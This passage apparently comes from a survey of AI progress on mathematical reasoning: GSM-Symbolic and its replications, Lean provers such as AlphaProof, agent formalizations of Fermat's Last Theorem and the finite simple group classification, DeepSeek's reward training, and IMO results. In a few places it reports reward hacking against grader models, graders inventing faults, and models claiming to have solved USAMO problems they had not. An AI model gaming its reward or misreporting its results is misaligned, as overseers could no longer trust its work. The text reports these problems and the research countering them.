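A harsher explanation was that the models weren't really reasoning, so better data or more users would not help much. The best-known evidence came from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by researchers at Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the originals. A model that understood the steps should do as well on the new questions as on the originals, so a lower score would suggest that it had relied on having seen the originals in training.

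Of the 25 models tested, most were small, and most did somewhat worse on the altered questions than on the originals. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then made the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces the cost to $18. With two such additions, the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, and that of GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%.

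Scores dropped most when a detail that didn't affect the answer was added to a question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no distracting detail, helped some but barely changed others' scores.

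Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were probably imitating the reasoning steps in their training data. They doubted that more data would help, and so disagreed with those who blamed a lack of data. When they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause, it got slightly better at questions of that kind but worse at questions with two added clauses.

Later work has weakened much of this evidence, partly on statistical grounds. A model that can solve 80% of such questions could easily score between 72 and 88 on a particular set of 100, so a drop of a few points may be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, accounts for the uncertainty in that score, and they acknowledge that the drops they reported are not statistically significant under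 its assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a significant change in only 8. The new questions also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals. Allowing for this removed the effect in half of those 8, so some of the models had probably struggled with the arithmetic rather than the logic.

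They did not study the irrelevant details, which had caused the biggest drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a replication from March 2026, tested these. Apple had not released the questions containing them, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and a second model, GPT-5.5, removed any whose added detail might reasonably affect the answer. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, but kept one that some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. Only 117 of the 945 questions remained. The models' scores fell about as much as in 2024 on the full set, but by at most 2 points on the 117, even for GPT-4o in the version that Mirzadeh and colleagues had probably used.

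This suggests that the models' answers often rested on sensible interpretations of why the question mentioned the detail. The replication isn't decisive, though, because a language model chose which questions to remove and may have removed the ones that tend to mislead language models. Some of the original mistakes are also hard to explain this way. One question gave the current prices of school supplies and said that they were 10% cheaper last year, and o1-preview took 10% off today's bill.

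The strong form of the pattern-matching explanation predicted that models, however large they became, would fail whenever the solution wasn't close to something in their training data. Open problems are the cleanest test of this prediction. Liang and colleagues' milder version, that models learn patterns and recombine them, is harder to refute. Such a model might still solve an open problem by combining known methods in a new way, but it should have more trouble where the solution needs a new theory.

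### Errors that multiply along a proof

Mirzadeh and colleagues also repeated a simpler argument, which applies even to a model that does reason. If each step of a proof is right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, a proof of n steps is entirely right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500. To have an even chance of getting 500 steps right, a model could average only about one error in 720 steps. If this was the main obstacle, success should fall steeply with the length of the proof, and models should rarely complete long proofs until they made almost no mistakes.

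The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only a few points in a long text carry much risk of error. If 10 of the 500 steps each have a 1% chance of error and the rest are almost certain to be right, the whole proof is right about 90% of the time. The paper adds that errors differ from one attempt to the next, so a majority vote removes many of them, though voting doesn't work for proofs.

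Errors can also make further errors more likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured accuracy on long, repetitive tasks and found that earlier steps affected the error rate at later ones. In the theoretical model of *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025), each step is less reliable than the one before. Both effects would make a long proof less likely to be correct than the simple calculation of 0.99ⁿ suggests.

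The calculation's most important assumption is that errors are never corrected. If the model rereads its proof and correctly repairs nine out of ten errors, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting all 500 steps right rises from under 1% to 61%. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and they complete long proofs largely by checking and revising. The calculation was therefore a strong argument against models that write a proof once, from start to finish, but a much weaker one against models that can find their own errors.

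### More computation at the time of answering

This did not rule out the more optimistic view that models could get much further by using more computation on each question. OpenAI had taken this approach with o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024. Yang and colleagues discussed it but called its effectiveness on advanced problems "an open question".

If the optimists were right, a model's proofs should improve as it gets more time to reason, even without Lean or a large new supply of human solutions. *GSM-Symbolic* contained some evidence for this. Most models did worse as the questions grew longer, but o1-preview scored 92.7% on the standard questions and 94.0% on those with two extra clauses. However, irrelevant details still lowered its score, and these were grade-school problems.

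Researchers also had reason to expect that extra computation would stop helping at some point. Cobbe and colleagues had seen scores fall when a search grew too large, probably because it produced wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. On proofs, which are harder to check, scores could start to fall much sooner. The first results on new Olympiad problems were poor. Even o1-pro, a version of o1 that used more computation, scored almost no points on the 2025 USAMO.

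## Learning from proof checkers, 2024 to 2026

Lean appealed to Yang and colleagues because it could check a model's proofs automatically, and the accepted proofs could then be used as new training data. Programs had already mastered chess and Go, which have fixed rules. The researchers hoped for something similar in mathematics, although the number of possible moves is infinite.

A reliable checker such as Lean makes even rare successes useful, because it can identify a correct proof among many failed attempts. If a model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one proof in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

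But if Lean rejects every attempt at a certain kind of problem, there is nothing to reinforce. The method therefore needs a large supply of problems in Lean, from very easy to very hard.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way. AlphaProof's design follows that of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

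The first step was to get enough problems. Hubert and colleagues had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, many times each, which produced about 80 million statements. Some were mistranslations, but these could still be useful for training, because a model can try to prove or disprove any precise statement. For example, the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros would be a good exercise in disproof.

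AlphaProof then tries to prove each statement by applying tactics (commands like `induction`) one at a time. At each step, a neural network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the resulting goals are, and a search program uses the estimates to decide which branches to extend. When a search succeeds, training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics that worked. The improved network can prove some statements it could not prove before, and those proofs become training examples for the next round.

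For the hardest problems there is one more step, which continues the training during the contest itself. AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem it is attempting, learns from the ones it can prove, and returns to the original. The first problem of the 2024 Olympiad is a good one for seeing why this might help. It asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even whole numbers. If α = 2, for example, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1).

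One easier variant would ask only about whole numbers. Odd numbers fail at n = 2, where the sum is 3α, which is odd. Another would ask only about α between 0 and 1. If n is the first number for which nα is at least 1, all the earlier terms are 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, which isn't a multiple of n. Adding an even number to α never changes whether the sum is a multiple of n, so these two short arguments cover much of the full proof.

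AlphaProof competed alongside AlphaGeometry 2, which works in a specialized language for geometry. Its rule-based program derives whatever follows from a diagram, and if that doesn't produce a proof, a language model proposes an extra point or line to draw. In July, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the two systems had together solved four of the six problems, earning 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

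The systems worked under easier conditions than human contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some problems, though they solved one within minutes. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems' proofs were sound, however, and no model working in ordinary language could do nearly as well at the time. Eight months later, most such models still scored almost nothing on the USAMO.

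### The limits in 2025

AlphaProof's success didn't mean that formal provers were good at mathematics in general. In May 2025, *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng et al., 2025) tested publicly downloadable provers on 5,560 Lean statements, ranging from school Olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems. The best, Kimina-Prover, proved 16.46% of them with 32 attempts at each. It had scored above 80% on MiniF2F, an older test of 244 school-contest problems, though perhaps with a larger version of the model or more attempts.

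The provers did best in algebra and poorly in areas such as calculus. They often tried to finish a proof with a single command that calls one of Lean's automatic procedures, when the proof needed several steps of reasoning. They did worse when given a human solution in ordinary language. The test didn't include AlphaProof, so the 16.46% figure applies only to the best public provers.

Building FormalMATH also showed how unreliable machine translation was. Language models translated problems into Lean, and 92.4% of the results were at least well-formed. Several other models then translated each statement back into ordinary language and compared it with the original. They unanimously approved only 32.7%. Yu and colleagues removed a few more by proving that they were false, and twelve people at the level of Olympiad medalists checked the rest, at $6.89 per statement, leaving 21.7%. Some of the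 discarded translations may have been correct, since a single objection was enough to reject one. But the experts also rejected more than a quarter of the statements that every model had approved.

Lean often lacked the definitions needed to state a problem in advanced mathematics. Mathlib had 82,847 definitions in 2024, which covered a good part of postgraduate mathematics but not many of the objects researchers study. Some gaps remain. In November 2026, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib to state the problem, as Buzzard noted on Xena.

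Projects to fill such gaps were slow. Buzzard's project at Imperial College London to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has funding from 2024 to 2029, and by then it aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. In an online chat of the Lean community (2024), one user said it would be "hopeless" for people to formalize an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, but thought AI might soon do a decent job of it.

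### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Agents built on general-purpose models then became good at writing Lean. An earlier version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps, but Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that it still needed a human "project manager". In August 2026, Claude agents formalized the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with very little management.

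Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that build on decades of other work. In outline, a solution of aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ in positive whole numbers, with p a prime greater than 2, would define a curve called the Frey curve. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, showed that such curves are "modular", meaning that each corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Earlier theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet imply that the Frey curve would then lead to a modular form of a type that doesn't exist.

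Anthropic's first attempts at a formal version failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, had helped build. Prove2Me keeps a single map of statements and the links between them. To prove a theorem T, an agent can write two simpler statements A and B, prove in Lean that they imply T, and leave A and B for other agents. Dozens of agents can therefore work in parallel, and none has to remember the whole proof.

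If A is false, any work on proving it is wasted, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma from the last day, which one Claude agent had approved using a general argument. Another agent found a counterexample by working through a specific case, before anyone had tried to write a proof.

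The agents' estimates were often far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. They estimated "weeks" for a later step, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one agent had already written the hard part for another purpose. At 10 p.m. on August 17, the eleventh day, an agent proved the last remaining statement. The proofs that depended on it were complete within seconds, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

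The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. A small team at Anthropic started the run, but Anthropic says that only one researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave mathematical guidance, in occasional remarks such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents wrote about six billion tokens and ran on a general-purpose research model, unlike AlphaProof, which was a specialized prover.

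Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming the statements it relies on, so the team rebuilt everything as one Lean project. The project used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no unfinished proofs. Another tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one. The team also ran the proof through nanoda, an independent program that does the same job as Lean's core checker.

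In September the security company Trail of Bits described a bug in Lean that made a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear to pass. Its report, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), says the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and that a fix was due in the next one. An independent checker makes it much less likely that the 13-million-line proof of the theorem depends on such an error.

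At present, the code offers a mathematician little beyond correctness. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude called it unreadable as mathematics. The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that this argument needs, so mathematicians can't cite these versions as the general results. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files duplicate a statement in another file word for word. When Lean and Mathlib were updated, 19% of the files needed individual repairs. The Imperial project is slower, but it is building general, readable mathematics that others can reuse.

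### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives a transformation that is also in the collection. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

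Formalizing even a small part of this used to take years. The Feit–Thompson theorem, an early step whose proof fills a 255-page paper, shows that every simple group outside the most basic family has an even number of elements. A team led by Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2012 in Coq, another proof assistant, and Lean's *Feit–Thompson odd-order theorem* puts it at about 170,000 lines. The first version in Lean, *odd-order*, followed in July 2026.

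On September 3, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reported that a team at Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize Feit–Thompson and three further theorems on the way to the classification of finite simple groups. Zhou Yuan, a team member, said the full classification was still very far off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom announced a formalization of the full classification.

| Formal proof | Written sources | Time | Lines of code |
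|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson, by people (2012) | 255-page paper | 15 people, six years | About 170,000 |
| Four theorems, Tsinghua (2026) | 1,037 pages | Seven months | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic (2026) | Wiles's 129 pages and the work behind them | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification, Axiom (2026) | About 15,000 pages | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The line counts don't fairly measure how much mathematics each project contains, because people write more compactly and the Fermat agents repeated themselves a lot. The times are more striking, although they don't include developing the tools.

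Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents. The agents started from a plan that divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). People seem to have had a larger part in this than in the Fermat run, since *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

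Most of the errors the work exposed in the published proof were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions. Axiom counted 34 departures from the published argument that were more serious. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on.

*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines "unbalanced" precisely. A normal subgroup of a group G is a smaller group inside G along which G can be broken down. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. Take an element t of G that has no effect when applied twice, like a half-turn, and let C be the group of all elements of G that commute with t. G is unbalanced if, for some such t, O(C) isn't contained in O(G).

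One example is the group G of the 2,520 rearrangements of seven cards that an even number of swaps can produce. Let t swap card 1 with card 2, and card 3 with card 4. Cycling cards 5, 6 and 7 commutes with t, and the three ways to cycle them, including leaving them in place, make up O(C). But G is simple, so O(G) contains only the rearrangement that moves nothing. G is therefore unbalanced.

The theorem lists the groups for which this can happen. Its 1986 proof relied on a false claim, and 虎嗅网 gives PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, as a counterexample to that claim. The flaw was in a central part of the classification and went uncorrected for 40 years, until someone had to write out every step. The theorem is still true. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a different proof, which required a new result.

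Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked the Lean definitions of the sporadic groups, but he wrote on Xena that the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If one of the 26 had been defined wrongly, the theorem's list would probably have left out a real simple group, making the statement false.

### How necessary is Lean?

Working in Lean helps most when a proof is long or has many authors. An agent can build on another agent's lemma without rereading its proof. Lean also catches small errors. OpenAI has retracted three of its October 2026 mathematics papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Lean may also help with discovery. Anthropic reports that when Claude works on new results, it often writes partial Lean proofs alongside the argument and seems to use them to test its ideas.

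The usual objection to Lean is that it makes the work longer and restricts where a model can start. Wiles could cite earlier theorems in a line, but the agents had to prove each one they needed. A model that writes ordinary mathematics can use any published theory, including theory that Mathlib lacks. It can also start from a problem as a person wrote it, whereas AlphaProof needed the problem translated into Lean first.

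These costs were a serious obstacle in 2025 but are much smaller now. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. At that price, a model can look for a proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean. This weakens the argument that models must search for proofs in Lean, but makes Lean more useful for checking the proofs they find.

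The two large projects don't settle whether Lean is needed for discovery, because both started from proofs that people had already written. Apart from repairing the classification, they mainly translated the arguments and filled in details. They are also weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim that formal reasoning was "indispensable". A better test had come in July 2025, when several companies tried that year's Olympiad problems with models that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

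## Reasoning models and the 2025 Olympiad results

OpenAI's o1 did much better on final-answer problems than earlier models by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, but OpenAI published little about how it trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and described the training in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a pretrained model could learn to reason at length from having its final answers marked right or wrong, with no worked solutions to imitate. Six months later, several AI systems each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

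### Rewards for right answers

Guo and colleagues started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the fine-tuning stage. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and had it write 16 attempts at each. For a mathematics problem, a program gave a reward if the final answer matched the answer key. The program gave a second reward for following the required format.

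The training compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt with reward r has an "advantage" of

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all the attempts at that problem. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the larger the effect.

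Suppose a model makes 8 attempts and 2 are right. Ignoring format, each right attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. If only one of the 8 is right, it gets about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

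If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This seriously limits learning from hard problems. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and at 0.1% the chance is under 2%.

Developers therefore need problems near the limit of what the model can do. For the Lean prover described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), ByteDance dropped problems that the model solved more than a quarter of the time. When a problem was too hard, the company had a model generate easier variants and trained the prover on those.

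DeepSeek's training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and to 86.7% with a majority vote. The model's working also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length. The model increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became common in its working. The working of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added further stages of training, including some fine-tuning, to produce R1, which scored only slightly higher on the AIME with one attempt, at 79.8%.

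### Problems and answers instead of written solutions

This method eased the shortage of data that Yang and colleagues had described. R1-Zero needed only problems and a way to check the answers, not the hundreds of thousands of written solutions that NuminaMath's developers had needed. An answer to an AIME problem can be checked against a single number. The model wrote the rest of its training material, about 5.3 million attempted solutions over the whole run.

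Guo and colleagues suspect that human solutions can limit a model, because people tend to leave out their checking and changes of direction. They conclude that the main requirements are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

Human writing still mattered, because the model's first successes depended on pretraining. DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. It also contained web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have picked up some of its reasoning from them indirectly.

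The larger problem was that proofs can't be graded against an answer key. Guo and colleagues had avoided using a second model to score the mathematics, because a model in training tends to find ways to raise its score without doing better work. They considered tasks without a reliable check to be still an open challenge for their method.

### Training a model to find faults in its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek observed that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. To address this, they set out to build a better grader and then use it to train a model to write proofs.

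They collected 17,503 contest problems that required proofs and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader model had to list the faults in each proof and predict the experts' score, and it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to theirs.

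A grader could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the fault that justified the score. Shao and colleagues therefore also trained the model to check whether the faults in a review were real and serious enough to explain the score. When they added this check to the grader's reward, the average quality of its reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the model that checked them. The grader predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

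The model that wrote the proofs also had to review and score its own work. The grader's score for the proof made up 76% of the model's reward. The other 24% depended on how close the model's own score was to the grader's and on how accurate its review was. The next table shows the reward in five cases, assuming the review is otherwise perfect.

| Grader's view of the proof | Model's view of its own proof | Reward |
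|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Complete | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Complete | 0 |

Bluffing therefore lowers the model's reward, and the best strategy is to find and fix the faults before finishing. Earlier training had given models no such incentive, because a confident guess on a final-answer problem carried no penalty.

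As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the grader had to improve too. Shao and colleagues had it review each new proof many times and counted a fault only if most follow-up checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced those from human experts. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in their checks.

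### Checking, revising and trying again

A scaffold can get some of the same benefit from a model without any more training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built one for models that anyone could use. They had noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one go, almost always used them all on an Olympiad problem. Even a trivial fact could take the model a few thousand tokens to prove. Their scaffold gives the model several turns:

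1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigor ahead of the final answer and tell it to report partial results if it can't finish.
2. The model reviews and improves the solution, with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. With new instructions to act as a grader, the model goes through the solution line by line and lists errors and gaps.
4. The model revises the solution using this list, and the scaffold returns to step 3.

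The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks. If serious errors recur, it discards the solution and starts again.

With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. When the testing project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the best one, they earned only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the points. The models were the same in both tests, but the scaffold had its own prompts and may have used more computation, so checking and revising may not account for the whole difference. MathArena also tried the scaffold on a new contest for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants.

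Repeated checking counters the accumulation of errors along a proof. If a 500-step proof has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance that the whole proof is right is under 1%. If each round of checking repairs half of the remaining errors, that chance rises to about 8% after one round, a little over 50% after three, and 92% after six.

This assumes that the repairs add no new errors and that the checker has some chance of catching each error. The second assumption is doubtful when the same model writes and checks the proof, because a model that used a false lemma in the proof may approve it every time.

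With Lean as the checker, that problem disappears. *Seed-Prover* shows how much revision can reduce the number of attempts needed. Its system took 8,192 attempts to prove one problem from the 2022 Olympiad without revision, but at most 256, counting revisions, when it could use Lean's error messages to revise its proofs.

DeepSeek checked proofs far more than Huang and Yang did. For each of the hardest problems, its model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the most promising proofs to address the faults it had found, repeating this until one proof passed all 64 reviews or 16 rounds had passed. This only works if the grader rarely reports faults that aren't there. If it wrongly objected to a sound proof one time in ten, the proof would pass five reviews 59% of the time, but would pass all 64 only about once in 850 tries.

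The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, according to expert graders. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Both contests were over before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included the problems or their solutions. When the model failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

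### Five of six problems in July 2025

The first Olympiad results had come in July, soon after the contest. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had earned 35 of 42 points. That model and an experimental OpenAI model read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Two other systems, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle (Harmonic, 2025, *Aristotle*), wrote their proofs in Lean.

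| System | Language of the proofs | Problems solved | Time | Who or what checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary language | 5 | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators |
| Experimental model (OpenAI) | Ordinary language | 5 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medalists, for OpenAI |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Lean, except geometry | 5 | Not given | Lean and a geometry program |
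| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Lean, except geometry | 4 by the deadline, 5 later | Up to several days | Lean and a geometry program |

A score of 35 was just enough for a gold medal. Only 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*.

Google's model explored several solutions in parallel and could combine them before answering. Google trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included proofs, and gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, which collects the companies' statements, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that o1 thought for seconds and this model for hours. His colleague Alexander Wei said that progress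 on proofs had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. OpenAI didn't explain how it did this, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new training and how much from longer reasoning.

The Lean systems needed more human help at the start because people had to translate the problems into Lean. Both systems then moved back and forth between informal ideas and formal proof. Aristotle drafted a proof in ordinary language, broke it into lemmas, translated them into Lean and tried to prove each one. If it couldn't prove some of them, it revised the list and tried again. For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first generated about 5,000 conjectures that might be useful, then tried to prove or disprove each one.

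Aristotle's work on Problem 4 shows what the formal step adds. The problem concerns sequences in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous one. For example, 72 is followed by 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. The three largest proper divisors of 78 are 39, 26 and 13, which also add up to 78, so every later number is 78.

In one informal draft, Aristotle wrote that once such a sequence falls, it becomes strictly decreasing, and that an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers can strictly decrease only if it "eventually becomes constant". But one fall doesn't guarantee another, and a strictly decreasing sequence can never be constant. A human grader could easily miss these mistakes. Translating the draft into Lean required specifying the exact kind of decrease, and Aristotle repaired the argument as it did so.

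No system solved Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays bare. The answer is 2,112, far fewer than the 4,048 tiles needed for an obvious arrangement, which leaves the diagonal bare. Even on a 4-by-4 grid, leaving the diagonal bare takes six tiles, while a pinwheel of four dominoes around a 2-by-2 square takes only five. A contestant has to find the better pattern and prove that no other uses fewer tiles.

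OpenAI's model gave no solution to Problem 6. Wei said that the model "knew" it didn't have a correct one, and that this ability had been an early sign that the research was working. This was a clear change from the spring, when nearly every model claimed to have solved USAMO problems that it hadn't.

The July results are strong evidence against Yang and colleagues' claim that formal reasoning was indispensable for further progress, at least up to Olympiad level. Two models working only in ordinary language solved as many problems as the best Lean systems. Yang and colleagues were right that progress depended on better ways to check proofs, but language models could do much of the checking.

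### Objections to the results

Tao warned against simple comparisons between the AI systems and the students. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days, rewrites the questions, lets them work together, offers hints, and submits only their best solution, or quietly withdraws if they don't find one. Under some of these conditions, students who might not reliably win bronze could reliably win gold. The AI companies did several similar things. For example, Seed-Prover had days to work and was given rewritten questions, while Google's model had hints and could compare several solutions.

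Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that the IMO had not officially marked OpenAI's proofs, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could check them. The IMO did officially mark Google's proofs, but Luong and Lockhart note that it confirmed only the proofs and did not examine the model or how Google had run it.

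Huang and Yang answered part of this objection by using commercial models and publishing their code. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote reported the first perfect scores by AI systems, this time in official testing. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, and had a fixed time to submit solutions to the IMO for grading. RedNote said that the rules forbade human intervention during the test, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The 2026 results make it hard to argue that the 2025 systems succeeded because of lenient marking, though they don't show how much computation those systems used.

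Doubts about grader models have lasted longer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models on 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. They made these by planting subtle errors in correct solutions, such as a lemma applied without justification. Each error was meant to lose a certain number of points. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and no model agreed with the experts that well.

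Grading improved when a model first wrote an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then selected the fairest one, but the error was only 14% lower than with the best earlier method.

Giving exact marks, as these tests required, is harder than deciding whether a proof is correct, so the tests don't show how often a grader would accept a false proof. They also don't undermine the July 2025 results, because people or computer programs checked those proofs. But inaccurate grading matters for training, and for open problems, which have no reference solution to compare with.

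Many mathematicians had the more basic objection that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. Contestants know that a fairly short solution exists and that it needs only school mathematics. The IMO tries to reject problems that resemble known ones, so models can't just recall the solutions, but solving such problems is weak evidence that a model can make progress on a question nobody has answered.

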